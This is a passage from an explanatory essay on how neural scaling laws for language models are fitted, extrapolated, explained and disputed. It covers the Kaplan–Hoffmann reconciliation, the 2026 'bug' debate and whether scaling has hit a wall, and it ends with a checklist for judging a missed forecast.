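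where *K* is another constant. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *α* at about 0.34 and *β* at about 0.28, which makes *κ* about 0.15. A tenfold increase in compute then removes 30% of the reducible loss. Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 is only a third as large because it describes the total loss and assumes no floor. It makes little sense to ask for "the" exponent of language models without saying which equation it belongs to.

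### The main tests up to GPT-4

Hestness and colleagues ran the first broad test in 2017. They found that error followed a power law in the size of the training set for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. The exponents were about −0.13 for translation, −0.07 for predicting words, −0.09 for predicting characters and −0.30 for speech. Two different network designs for predicting words gave almost exactly the same exponent. A better design lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper.

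The power law held only over a middle range. With fewer than about 25 pictures per category, the image models did no better than guessing among the 1,000 categories. Hestness and colleagues expected the error to stop falling once there was enough data, but they saw this only in toy problems.

Their translation results also show that a fitted constant *E* is easy to misread, because it may reflect a limit of the experiment rather than of the data. When they kept the model's size fixed, a power law plus a constant matched the errors to within 0.6%, with exponents of −0.36 and −0.30 for the two sizes they tried. When they used the best model size for each amount of data, the exponent was only −0.13. The constant in the fixed-size curves came largely from small models running out of capacity, so a larger model could get below it.

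Kaplan and colleagues extended the test to transformers, the network design behind the GPT models, and to compute. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that encode the vocabulary and word positions, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Loss followed the pure power law over eight orders of magnitude of compute. They also derived a compute exponent of 0.054 from curves that describe how loss falls during training, compared with the 0.050 they had fitted directly. This agreement is better evidence than a close fit alone, because the two numbers could easily have disagreed.

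In the thesis *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, Rosenfeld (2021) fitted error as a joint function of model size and dataset size across vision and language tasks and reported that the function extrapolated well.

Brown and colleagues extended the range by plotting the training curves of their eight GPT-3 models along with six much smaller ones, the smallest with about 100,000 parameters. Their line for the most efficient use of compute, quoted above, is 2.57 · *C*^(−0.048). Kaplan's law, published four months earlier, comes to about 2.66 · *C*^(−0.050) in the same units and predicts a loss of 1.76 at GPT-3's compute, within 2% of the 1.73 on the new line. The agreement is impressive given that the two studies used different training text. But Brown and colleagues did not specify what departure from the power law would have counted as a failure.

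Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They chose the five constants in their equation to minimise the Huber loss between the predicted and observed logarithms of the models' loss. The Huber loss penalises large errors less heavily than squaring them would, so a single outlying run has less influence on the fit. Chinchilla used at least ten times the compute of any of these runs. Its success mainly supported their advice on dividing compute between parameters and data, rather than the equation's ability to predict its loss to the second decimal place.

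The longest extrapolation was OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss. According to Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, OpenAI fitted a power law to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was accurate. Plausible curves that agree on the small runs can differ by more than 10% when extrapolated that far, so the forecast could easily have failed. But it is a single success, and OpenAI could choose whether to publicise it. OpenAI's technical report also withheld GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

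### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Suppose a laboratory has trained models using between 1 and 1,000 petaflop/s-days of compute. One engineer fits GPT-3's pure power law, while another assumes an irreducible loss of 1 and fits 1 + 1.57 · *C*^(−0.0897).

| Compute *C* | 2.57 · *C*^(−0.048) | 1 + 1.57 · *C*^(−0.0897) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 | 2.57 | 0% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.28 | 1% |
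| 100 | 2.06 | 2.04 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 1.65 | 1.69 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.32 | 1.45 | 10% |

The two curves' exponents differ by almost a factor of two, but between 1 and 1,000 petaflop/s-days the curves never differ by more than about 1.2%. Slightly uneven tuning could hide a gap of that size, so both engineers' graphs could look convincing. At GPT-3's compute they would have predicted losses of 1.73 and 1.75, so even GPT-3's result would hardly have settled the argument. At a million petaflop/s-days the difference is 10%, far outside the 1.4% error band from the earlier example.

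*A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a 2022 forum post, adjusted the published Kaplan and Hoffmann equations to plot them on one graph. By its formulas, the two predicted losses stay within about 2.5% of each other from 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations. But at 10²⁶ operations, Kaplan's equation gives a loss of 1.32 and Hoffmann's gives 1.80.

More runs in the same range help less than one might hope. In *Detectability limits of scaling laws*, Kirkley (2026) derives the smallest difference between two exponents that any method of analysis could detect in a given dataset. He studies cities, organisms and other growing systems, and finds that many of the available datasets are probably too limited to distinguish between competing theories. His formula doesn't carry over directly to training runs, but data from those runs may be too limited in the same way.

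Researchers also make choices after seeing their data. Kaplan and colleagues left vocabulary parameters out of their count because this gave a cleaner trend. They also dropped single-layer networks, whose results formed a visible lump in the curve, and corrected for inefficient batch sizes, which changed the compute exponent from 0.057 to 0.050. They had good reasons for these choices, but the change in the exponent alone alters the predicted loss by about 10% when compute increases a millionfold.

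Each free parameter also makes a law harder to refute. The pure power law has two, adding *E* makes three, and Hoffmann's equation has five. If the loss at large scale comes out higher than expected, a supporter can raise *E* and keep the power law.

Broken power laws go further. Caballero and colleagues, in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, point out that test loss usually follows a power law but not always, and that other measures of performance can bend or even reverse direction as models grow. Their alternative joins several power laws with smooth bends. With one bend it can be written as

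*L* = *E* + *a* · *C*^(−*k*) · (1 + (*C*/*d*)^(1/*f*))^(−*cf*)

where *d* is the compute at which the bend occurs, *c* is the change in the exponent and *f* sets how gradual the bend is. Well below *d* the reducible loss falls with exponent *k*, and well above it with exponent *k* + *c*. This equation has six free parameters, and each further bend adds three.

A bend may well be real, and an equation that allows for one can then forecast better than a straight line. But small runs may give no sign of a later bend. If GPT-3's line had a sharp bend at *C* = 10,000, with *f* = 0.1, after which the loss stopped falling, the bent curve would differ from the straight one by less than one part in a billion at *C* = 1,000. Even careful fitting of the small runs would not reveal the bend. Supporters and sceptics therefore both need to specify the number and positions of any bends before the next run.

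### Extrapolation tests since 2025

Most recent work still fits curves to finished runs. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the best loss of ordinary language models again followed an approximate power law over the compute budgets tested. Its power law has no floor on the loss, which is reasonable for comparing models within that range but risky for predicting loss far beyond it.

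*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted Hoffmann's equation to diffusion models, which generate text by gradually refining a noisy or masked version of it instead of writing one token after another. The form of the law carried over to this method, with exponents similar to those of ordinary models, but its constants did not. For the same compute, the best diffusion model needed 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as the Chinchilla rule prescribes.

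The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* says that later work has reproduced Hoffmann's result and found it robust to sizable perturbations. That is fair for the advice to increase parameters and data together, but less so for the fitted equation. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed part of the original data and found that the published constants did not fit it adequately. Their own fit differed substantially. A curve can therefore have the right general form and still forecast poorly.

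*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) is the most direct recent test of the power law, and the least favorable to it. It refitted the equation to Hoffmann's data using an improved version of the fitting procedure. The equation described the runs well when it was fitted to all of them. When it was fitted only to runs with less compute, it predicted those with more compute poorly, and its errors grew with the gap in compute. The good fit to the full dataset therefore did not show how well the equation would forecast.

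The paper proposes a rival model of loss, so its authors had a reason to look for weaknesses in Hoffmann's. Their data come from models that are small by current standards. Even so, the result counts against using this equation for exact forecasts. It is weaker evidence against the looser claim that loss follows some power law with a floor, since an equation of that kind described the whole dataset when fitted afterwards.

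OpenAI's success with GPT-4 is compatible with this failure. OpenAI needed to predict only one run, which it could design to resemble the small ones. Hoffmann's equation has to predict the loss for every combination of parameters and tokens, including lopsided ones that no laboratory would choose for an expensive model. Citations of either result should specify which kind of prediction was tested.

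### Explaining the exponent

A fitted exponent is a measurement. If a theory could also derive the exponent from facts about the data or the network, the two values might disagree, and the curve could fail a test before anyone trained a large model. Such a disagreement has already happened once. Hestness and colleagues note that earlier theories mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1 for training set size, whereas they measured −0.07 to −0.35 in real applications.

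One family of newer theories explains the power law by the number of independent ways the data can vary. Photographs of a face turning from left to right contain thousands of pixel values, but only the angle changes, so the pictures lie along a one-dimensional curve. If real data vary in *d* independent ways and a network approximates the right answer with *N* flat pieces, the width of each piece is proportional to *N*^(−1/*d*). A flat piece differs from a smooth curve by an amount proportional to its width squared, and squaring that error gives a loss proportional to *N*^(−4/*d*). The loss therefore falls more slowly with *N* when *d* is larger.

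This theory could fail in a way that a fitted curve cannot, because researchers can try to measure *d* separately. If parameters are treated as pieces, Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 implies about 12 dimensions, while Kaplan's exponent for model size, 0.076, implies about 53. The implied dimension of the data thus depends on whether the fit includes an irreducible loss.

A second account divides the data into separate skills. It assumes that the *k*-th most useful skill reduces the loss by an amount proportional to *k*^(−(*α*+1)), and that a model with capacity *N* learns the first *N* skills. Adding up the skills the model has not learned gives a remaining loss proportional to *N*^(−*α*). The power law in the loss therefore depends on assuming a power law in the usefulness of skills.

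Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, tries to explain the origin of that second power law. He uses percolation theory, which studies how randomly filled sites on a grid join into clusters. In his model, a cluster is a set of examples that one rule can handle. At a critical density of filled sites, cluster sizes follow a power law, and for data with six or more dimensions the theory fixes *α* at 1. Above that density, a single cluster dominates and the account based on dimensions applies. Brill tested the theory on toy datasets he generated from percolation simulations. He measures model size in independent degrees of freedom and leaves open how to convert these to parameters, so the predicted exponent of 1 does not yet conflict with Hoffmann's 0.34.

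Liu and his colleagues instead explain the power law by the network itself. They argue that a language model has to store many more features than its width *m* can hold without interference, and that this interference adds a loss proportional to 1/*m*. The layers mostly average out one another's errors, leaving a loss proportional to 1/*ℓ*, where *ℓ* is the number of layers. The way models turn their outputs into probabilities slows learning, which adds a third loss, inversely proportional to the cube root of training time.

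A model has about 12*m*²*ℓ* parameters. If width and depth grow together, each is proportional to the cube root of *N*, which gives an exponent of 1/3 for parameters. Training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the exponent for data is also 1/3. The formula for *κ* then gives an exponent of 1/6 for compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by about 32%.

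Liu checked this against the roughly 200 of Hoffmann's runs with the lowest losses. The fitted exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The width and depth exponents agree well with the predicted value of 1, although the theory had also allowed 3 for depth, and only the fit ruled that out. The data exponent is more than three standard errors below the predicted 1/3. Liu attributes the gap to the runs having different learning rates, which makes the number of tokens an imperfect measure of training time. This could have been the kind of excuse that worried Popper, but Liu tested it on the Pythia models, where he could calculate training time directly, and found exponents close to 1/3.

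All of this explains numbers that were known before the theory. Predictions about experiments whose results are not yet known are more valuable. Liu expects the exponents to stay much the same when the structure of the data changes, as long as the next token is usually fairly predictable. On the data-based accounts, by contrast, the exponent should change if the dimension of the data or the distribution of skills changes. Liu also expects extra training steps to keep lowering the loss without a matching supply of new text, provided the existing text is good and varied enough.

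Researchers could therefore test the theories against each other by training one architecture on several bodies of text with different structures. Hestness and colleagues came close to this when one of their architectures gave exponents of −0.07 for words and −0.09 for characters. The difference seems to support the data-based accounts, but they fitted pure power laws with no term for irreducible loss, and the two engineers' curves show how much adding that term can change an exponent. A fair comparison would first have to estimate the irreducible loss of each text.

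## When a predicted curve fails

When a large model misses its forecast, either the law is wrong or the experiments behind the forecast were flawed. The best-documented case, about how a laboratory should divide its compute between a larger model and more training text, took researchers about four years to resolve.

### Kaplan against Hoffmann

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best number of parameters grows with compute, *C*, as *C*^0.73, which leaves *C*^0.27 for the number of tokens. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow as roughly *C*^0.50. Given 100 times more compute, a laboratory following Kaplan's exponents would train a model 29 times larger on 3.5 times as much text, while one following Hoffmann's would increase both tenfold. GPT-3 had fewer than 2 training tokens per parameter, as the 2026 essay *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* points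 out, while Chinchilla had 20.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, the size of each parameter adjustment. Engineers usually lower it towards the end of a run, and the loss then drops noticeably. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run. Losses measured partway through a run therefore missed this final drop, which made short runs look worse than they should. Later experiments gave this reasonable suspicion little support.

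Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, blame the way Kaplan's team counted parameters. Some of a language model's parameters, called embedding parameters, simply store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left these out of its count. The omission hardly matters in a large model. The number of embedding parameters is proportional to the network's width, but the number of other parameters grows as the cube of the width if depth grows in step. The formula that Pearce and Song fitted to Hoffmann's models gives these shares:

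| Other parameters | Embedding parameters as a share of the total |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 83% |
| 10 million | 51% |
| 1.5 billion | 3.5% |
| 175 billion | 0.2% |

Kaplan's models went up to only 1.5 billion parameters by this count, so many of them were in the range where the omission matters.

The effect on the exponent follows from Hoffmann's equation, in which the best model size grows as compute to the power *β*/(*α* + *β*). With *α* = 0.348 and *β* = 0.366, that power is 0.51. In a very small model, almost all the parameters are embedding parameters, so the total grows only as the cube root of the number that Kaplan's team counted. For example, making the counted part eight times larger doubles the total. As the counted part grows, the term for model size therefore shrinks with an exponent of *α*/3 instead of *α*. The best counted size then grows as compute to the power *β*/(*α*/3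 + *β*), or 0.76, even if the training runs are flawless.

To check the argument, Pearce and Song simulated training curves from Hoffmann's equation for 20 models across Kaplan's range of sizes. They counted parameters as Kaplan had and fitted a power law, which gave an exponent of 0.78, or 0.74 with Hoffmann's original constants. The simulation assumes that the equation holds for models thousands of times smaller than any Hoffmann trained, so Pearce and Song also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. These runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Switching from Kaplan's training schedule to Hoffmann's raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann's explanation required it to fall.

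In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result on newer data, then corrected the suspected faults one by one. Kaplan's team had not counted the compute used by the network's last layer, which turns its output into a score for every token. Including it moved the result towards Hoffmann's. Shortening the warm-up, an opening phase in which the learning rate rises from near zero, moved it closer still. Kaplan's warm-up had the same length for every model, which was too long for small ones and made them seem to need more text. Porian and colleagues then tuned the training settings separately for each model size, and the result nearly matched Hoffmann's. It did so even with a constant learning rate, which counts strongly against the schedule explanation.

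The two accounts are not fully consistent. Pearce and Song attribute the whole gap to parameter counting at small scale, while Porian and colleagues also need corrections for warm-up and tuning to explain it. But they agree that counting mattered, that the schedule mattered little and that Hoffmann's exponent is the right one for large models.

The refuted claim is that the best size of a large model grows as *C*^0.73. The exponent still describes small models whose parameters are counted in Kaplan's way, but that is much less useful. The power-law form holds for total parameters, but not for the non-embedding parameters Kaplan plotted. Pearce and Song show that the relation between non-embedding parameters and compute bends at small scale, so a straight line fitted there is only a local approximation. This doesn't directly test the weak reading, because loss can fall as a power law in compute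 under either way of dividing the budget.

An explanation of a failed prediction deserves belief when it also gives the size and direction of the failure. Pearce and Song gave both by deriving Kaplan's wrong exponent from the correct equation and Kaplan's known method of counting parameters. A supporter of Kaplan's law could have said truthfully in 2022 that the two experiments were just different, but that would not have explained why the exponent was off by that amount in that direction.

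### An error in the correction

Hoffmann's team estimated the best model size by three methods. They varied the number of training tokens for models of fixed size, varied the model size at fixed compute, and fitted their five-constant equation to all the runs. The first two methods gave a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, but the fitted equation gave a different one.

The poor fit that Besiroglu and colleagues reported in *Chinchilla Scaling* was not the only warning sign. The published confidence intervals were also suspicious, because intervals that narrow would have required hundreds of thousands of training runs and Hoffmann's team had about 400. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted instead, the equation is

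*L* = 1.817 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2,085/*D*^0.366

With Chinchilla's compute, the original constants imply an optimal model of about 41 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, or 59 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants imply 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to the 70 billion and 1.4 trillion that DeepMind used. In effect, DeepMind had followed its two other methods instead of its own equation.

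The original fit was wrong because the fitting program had averaged the error over the runs instead of adding it up, which made the improvement from each step so small that the program stopped too early. Hoffmann's team publicly acknowledged the mistake. The correction supported their main advice, but anyone who had used the published constants to forecast loss or estimate costs had to redo the work, including researchers at Epoch AI, where Besiroglu and his colleagues worked.

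Errors of this kind are hard for outsiders to find. A survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, found that fits are extremely sensitive to choices of method. Forty-five of the papers described their trends with a power law, but most left out details needed to reproduce the fit. Without those details, a reader who sees two different exponents can't tell whether the models behaved differently or the researchers fitted the curves differently. The survey includes a checklist of what to report.

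### The 2026 argument about a "bug"

The dispute resumed in the summer of 2026, when Diogo Almeida, who had worked on training large models at OpenAI, published a blog post called "Scaling Laws, Honestly". The news site Wallstreetcn republished a sensational Chinese article that spread his argument under the title *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧* (roughly, "OpenAI collapses: the original scaling law had a bug, and a trillion in compute went up in smoke").

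According to Wallstreetcn, Almeida says a bug made the original law wrong. Kaplan's team gave every model the same budget of about 130 billion tokens and reduced the learning rate almost to zero by the end of training. Progress flattened as the learning rate fell, so the models looked as if more text would no longer help them. Kaplan's team wrote that the results barely depended on the learning-rate schedule. Almeida replies that this was true within the fixed budget but not in the setting the law was meant to describe, where data is unlimited. He admits that he missed the problem too while at OpenAI.

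This is close to the explanation Hoffmann's team proposed in 2022, but experiments from 2024 are evidence against it. Porian and colleagues recovered Hoffmann's result without any learning-rate decay, and Pearce and Song found that the schedule made little difference. Almeida may be right that the schedule was badly designed, but that flaw did not necessarily cause the wrong exponent. Lilian Weng's June 2026 review, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, covers the same disagreement and describes scaling laws as fundamentally about allocating compute between model size and data. According to Wallstreetcn, she too discusses parameter counting as the mainstream explanation.

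The corrected equation gives a rough estimate of how much compute the mistake wasted. It predicts a loss of 2.01 for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Using the same compute on 53 billion parameters and 990 billion tokens would have given 1.99, an improvement of less than 1%. But because returns diminish so steeply, a well-balanced model could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 60% of the compute. The equation's constants come from different training text, so these figures are only indicative. Wasting 40% of the compute on one of the largest training runs of its day is serious, but much less so than the headline suggests. According to *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?*, Almeida himself asks only for a corrective note on the original paper.

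### Has scaling hit a wall?

The Kaplan dispute concerned published numbers, but much of the argument since late 2024 has not. That autumn, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI was seeing diminishing returns from scaling up its next models, a report Roucher summarises in *Scaling laws*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, commented on the debate that scaling laws "are not physical laws" but empirical observations, and Marcus took his remarks as vindication.

 

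*Gary Marcus vindicated on the limits of scaling?*, a blog post, quotes Nadella's point with approval. The point is fair, but "the wall" can mean different things. Suppose a laboratory has a model with a loss of 1.90 and forecasts 1.87 for a successor with ten times the compute. If the successor finishes at 1.89, the forecast has failed, and the law may have failed too. If it finishes at 1.87 and customers hardly notice the difference, the result is consistent with the law, but the returns are disappointing. If the laboratory can't find enough chips or text to train the successor, the forecast remains untested.

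The numbers in this example roughly follow the corrected equation for GPT-4 and a model with ten times the compute, assuming GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and divided them well between model size and training data. The predicted fall in loss is only 1.5%, because most of the remaining loss is irreducible. Kaplan's law, which includes no irreducible loss, predicts 11%. Someone who expected Kaplan's improvement could easily conclude that scaling had hit a wall, even if the larger model were exactly on Hoffmann's curve. In *Leon Lang's Shortform*, Lang asks whether the reported bending of the straight lines is only an artefact, and an irreducible loss would bend a line whose equation has no term for it.

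Neither side of the public argument has offered much evidence about loss. In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, Marcus treats Meta's and xAI's troubles in early 2026 as two hugely expensive experiments whose results count against scaling. Meta's new model was good but not great, and Elon Musk had conceded that xAI "was not built right first time around". But a company can build a model badly, and Musk's words suggest he thought xAI had. On the other side, the investor Gavin Baker, in a podcast quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Climbing the Scaling Wall*, calls Google's Gemini 3 arguably the first real test of the pre-training law in years and says the law held. The quality of a product neither confirms nor refutes a loss curve.

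Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon. The sceptics it quotes make a different argument, and they could be right even if every loss forecast succeeds. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, says that scaling language models will not by itself produce human-level AI, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever says the field has returned to an "age of research".

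A laboratory that runs out of new text and repeats the old can still make a forecast that could prove wrong. According to the lecture notes *Scaling Laws*, the benefit of each repetition declines predictably, and beyond some point extra compute is better used to add parameters.

A prediction that scaling will hit a wall is more useful if it includes the wall's location. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes such a prediction. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore argue that interference between crowded features causes much of a model's error. If they are right, this source of error should vanish once the model's width equals the size of its vocabulary, and making the model wider should then stop helping. GPT-3 had a width of 12,288 and a vocabulary of about 50,000, so the predicted limit is about four times its width. An experimenter could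 approach the limit with much less compute by giving a small model a small vocabulary.

### Poor returns on a curve that holds

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord makes the best case for disappointment with scaling. He accepts that the curves are smooth and long-lasting, and argues that they are evidence of poor but predictable scaling. If accuracy means one divided by the test loss, Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 implies that the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as some fixed power of its size, but they rarely mean a power above 3.

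Ord also notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of its predecessor. In most fields, people would expect 70 times the resources to bring a noticeable improvement, and if they kept needing such increases, they would take it as a sign that the approach was going badly.

How bad the returns look depends on the measure. The 20th power comes from an equation with no floor on the loss. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the reducible loss, the corrected version of Hoffmann's equation gives a power of about 5.6, so halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute rather than a million times. Ord fairly points out, however, that total loss falls even more slowly on Hoffmann's curve than on a power law. Both descriptions are accurate, and we can't tell from loss alone which improvement is worth paying for.

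Another possible reply is that algorithms are improving. Ord cites Epoch AI's estimate that compute grows fourfold each year while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three, which together are equivalent to a twelvefold increase in compute. He answers that needing less compute for a given result doesn't change the steepness of the curve, as Hestness and colleagues had found for better network designs. Still, a threefold saving every year matters a great deal when progress is measured over time, and Ord agrees that progress over time has been impressive.

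He attributes the laboratories' enthusiasm to economics. They saw that a big company could afford training runs thousands of times larger, and that the result might be valuable enough to justify the cost. A small improvement in accuracy could bring a large financial return, for instance by allowing a system to replace human labour or improve its own design. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answers the sceptics more bluntly in The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He thinks betting against scaling looks misguided and cites an OpenAI model that disproved a mathematical conjecture, though he concedes that models seem much worse than people at very long tasks requiring judgment.

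Ord's calculation doesn't test the weak reading, because he assumes that the power law holds. But his argument does count against anyone who cites the straightness of the line as proof that scaling is efficient.

### What counts as compute

Most of these arguments concern pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, laboratories have also advertised gains from compute used for reinforcement learning and inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rewards successful attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. Inference means running a finished model, and a laboratory can use more compute there by letting the model reason for longer or try several times.

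OpenAI's chart for o1, which Ord reproduces, shows accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rising steadily with the logarithm of both kinds of compute. Its resemblance to Kaplan's graph is misleading because the vertical axis shows the share of problems solved, which can't exceed 100%. If a model solves half the problems and gains 10 percentage points from each tenfold increase in compute, the trend must end after five such increases. The chart also doesn't measure test loss on ordinary text, which reinforcement learning doesn't aim to reduce.

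Extra inference can improve results without any change to the model. Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, its attempts are independent, and a program can recognise a correct answer. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 40% for ten attempts and 99.4% for a hundred. Anyone comparing two models to judge the effect of training compute therefore has to give both the same inference budget.

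Whether GPT-5 counts against the scaling hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is defined. Epoch AI judged in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than its earlier model GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was generally more capable. This is a counterexample to a crude version of the hypothesis, in which the model with more training compute is always more capable. A supporter can reasonably reply that capability grows with compute only when the data and methods stay the same, but can then no longer cite every improvement from one product to the next as evidence for scaling.

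In a blog post on the practical difficulties of scaling, the machine learning practitioner Beren observes that the target of scaling has moved from parameters to compute, to data and its quality, and then to reinforcement learning and inference. He thinks that clear scaling laws exist only for the relation between model size, the amount of data from one fixed source, and loss on held-out data from that source. People then cite those laws to support the much looser idea that more of something helps. OODA Loop's *A new AI scaling law shell game?* raises a similar suspicion in its title, that the target keeps being moved.

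Broadening a term's definition is often legitimate. For example, two conflicting results agreed once model size was defined to include every parameter instead of only some. Adding reinforcement learning to "compute" could also be legitimate if researchers publish a separate curve for it, state which results would contradict that curve, and still test the old claim about pre-training separately. It becomes a problem when a supporter adds the new kind of compute only after the old kind falls short, and then reports that scaling has continued as predicted. Lakatos would have asked what the revised claim predicts that the original did not.

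A predicted curve is also harder to test when nobody can count the compute directly. Researchers often combine hardware and better methods into "effective compute", and estimate a new method's contribution by how much less compute it needs to reach an old loss. If they then plot the same models' loss against effective compute, the points will lie on the curve by construction. Lu proposes reading the compute in the classical law as "logical compute", an abstraction that leaves out many details of how a system does the work, and uses this to explain why the laws carry over from one generation of technology to the next. The idea may be right, but it is testable only if someone can measure logical compute without first looking at the loss.

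### What outsiders can test

Outsiders generally have at best an estimate of training compute for each of the leading closed models of 2026, and no test loss to compare with a forecast. The compute estimate might be wrong by a factor of three, but at GPT-4's scale that would change the loss predicted by the corrected equation by less than 1%, so a rough estimate might be good enough. The missing loss is the greater obstacle. With compute estimates alone, people can check how fast training runs are growing and whether models with more compute usually score higher, which tests a much looser claim.

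Scaling predictions are easier to test on models with downloadable parameters, because their developers often publish the number of parameters and training tokens, and anyone can measure the loss on a text of their choice. A fair test still needs several models of different sizes trained on the same data, split into tokens the same way.

A fair test also has to use an equation that accounts for both model size and the amount of training data. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run for millions of users. That took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The corrected equation predicts a loss of 2.02 for this combination, compared with 1.97 for the best use of the same compute. On a graph of loss against compute, the model would therefore appear to miss the curve by almost 3% even if it matched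 the equation's prediction exactly.

### A checklist for judging a miss

1. Find the forecast as it stood before the run. It should name the version of the law, the range of compute, the loss and the error band. Without such a record, the result can suggest a new law but can't refute an old one.
2. Compare the miss with the error band, and express it as a share of the reducible loss as well as the total.
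3. Check whether the laboratory changed the data, the tokens or the balance between parameters and text. If it did, recalculate the forecast for the model it actually trained.
4. Count parameters and operations the same way in the small runs and the large one, including the embeddings and the last layer.
5. Ask whether the engineers tuned the small models as carefully as the large one, with a suitable warm-up and learning rate for each.
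6. Refit the small runs by a second method, preferably with someone else's program. Disagreement between methods exposed the error in Hoffmann's equation.
7. Test the proposed excuse. Correcting the alleged fault should remove a miss of about the observed size, and putting the fault back should reproduce it.
8. Limit the number of repairs in advance. If the checks find nothing and a repeat run misses again, record which version of the law has failed and which looser versions remain.

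## Testing the link between lower loss and greater ability

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find the weak reading interesting only if lower loss brings greater ability. The usual reason to expect this link is the compression hypothesis, which needs its own tests.

### From prediction to ability

The argument that lower loss brings greater ability has three steps. First, a model can't predict text it has never seen from memory alone, so it has to find regularities that summarise its training text compactly. Second, the most compact summary will describe the process that produced the text. Third, a model that contains such a description can use it for tasks other than continuing text, such as answering questions about cases the text never covered.

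A model with a lower loss can literally compress text into a smaller file. A coding program can use the model's predictions to store each token in about −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. If the model gave "table" a probability of 10%, storing it takes 3.3 bits, and at 20% it takes 2.3.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a well-known version of the argument in a 2023 interview that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin quote. He said that a model has to understand the reality that led to the next token in order to predict that token well. He accepted that the model learns statistics, but thought that compressing them requires understanding what in the world creates them. In a talk the same year, he linked this to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data.

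*The Scaling Hypothesis* adds a reason why a network might learn a rule rather than memorise a list. Gwern guesses that a general method of addition would take up as much space in a network as tens of thousands of memorised sums, so memorising takes less space when there is little data. But there are 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers alone. With enough examples, the list would need more space than the method, and training should lead the network to learn the method.

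Gwern also argues that the last improvements in loss are the most valuable. If a model has a character speak ten sentences after dying, the mistake adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character of text to its loss. He compares this with human decisions. Almost everyone can pick up a mug of tea, and people differ mainly in the rare choices they make, but a single bad one can put someone in jail.

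This argument is about ideal prediction. A model that predicted text as well as a person in every situation would have to understand a great deal, but Gwern himself wondered whether reaching that level might take more text than exists. The argument doesn't establish how much a model with a loss of 2.0 understands.

Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* describes how lower loss could lead to greater ability without requiring a model of the world. If a task takes 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it completes the task 36.8% of the time. At 99.99% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. A tiny gain in prediction could therefore make a task that looked impossible look solved. But the calculation assumes that errors are random. As a reader comments beneath the essay, a model may instead keep failing at steps that require a skill it lacks, in which case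 greater reliability on other steps won't help.

### The trouble with "simplest"

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin doubt the step from compression to a model of the world. Supporters of that step believe statistical learning theory guarantees that a model with low error on unseen data is close to the simplest one that can predict the data. Simplicity here is measured by VC dimension, which describes how flexible a family of models is and also bears on falsifiability. If a family's VC dimension is small compared with the number of training examples, a model from that family that does well on those examples will probably do about as well on new ones.

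The guarantee covers the model's error but not its contents, so researchers who conclude that the simplest model must be a simulation of the physical world are adding their own inference. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also note that philosophers disagree about whether the guarantee depends on simplicity at all, citing a critique by Herrmann (2020) and a defence by Sterkenburg (2023). Engineers usually judge a network's complexity before training, by counting its parameters. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin found little research on how a network's complexity changes as it learns, so even the claim that better predictors are simpler lacks direct support.

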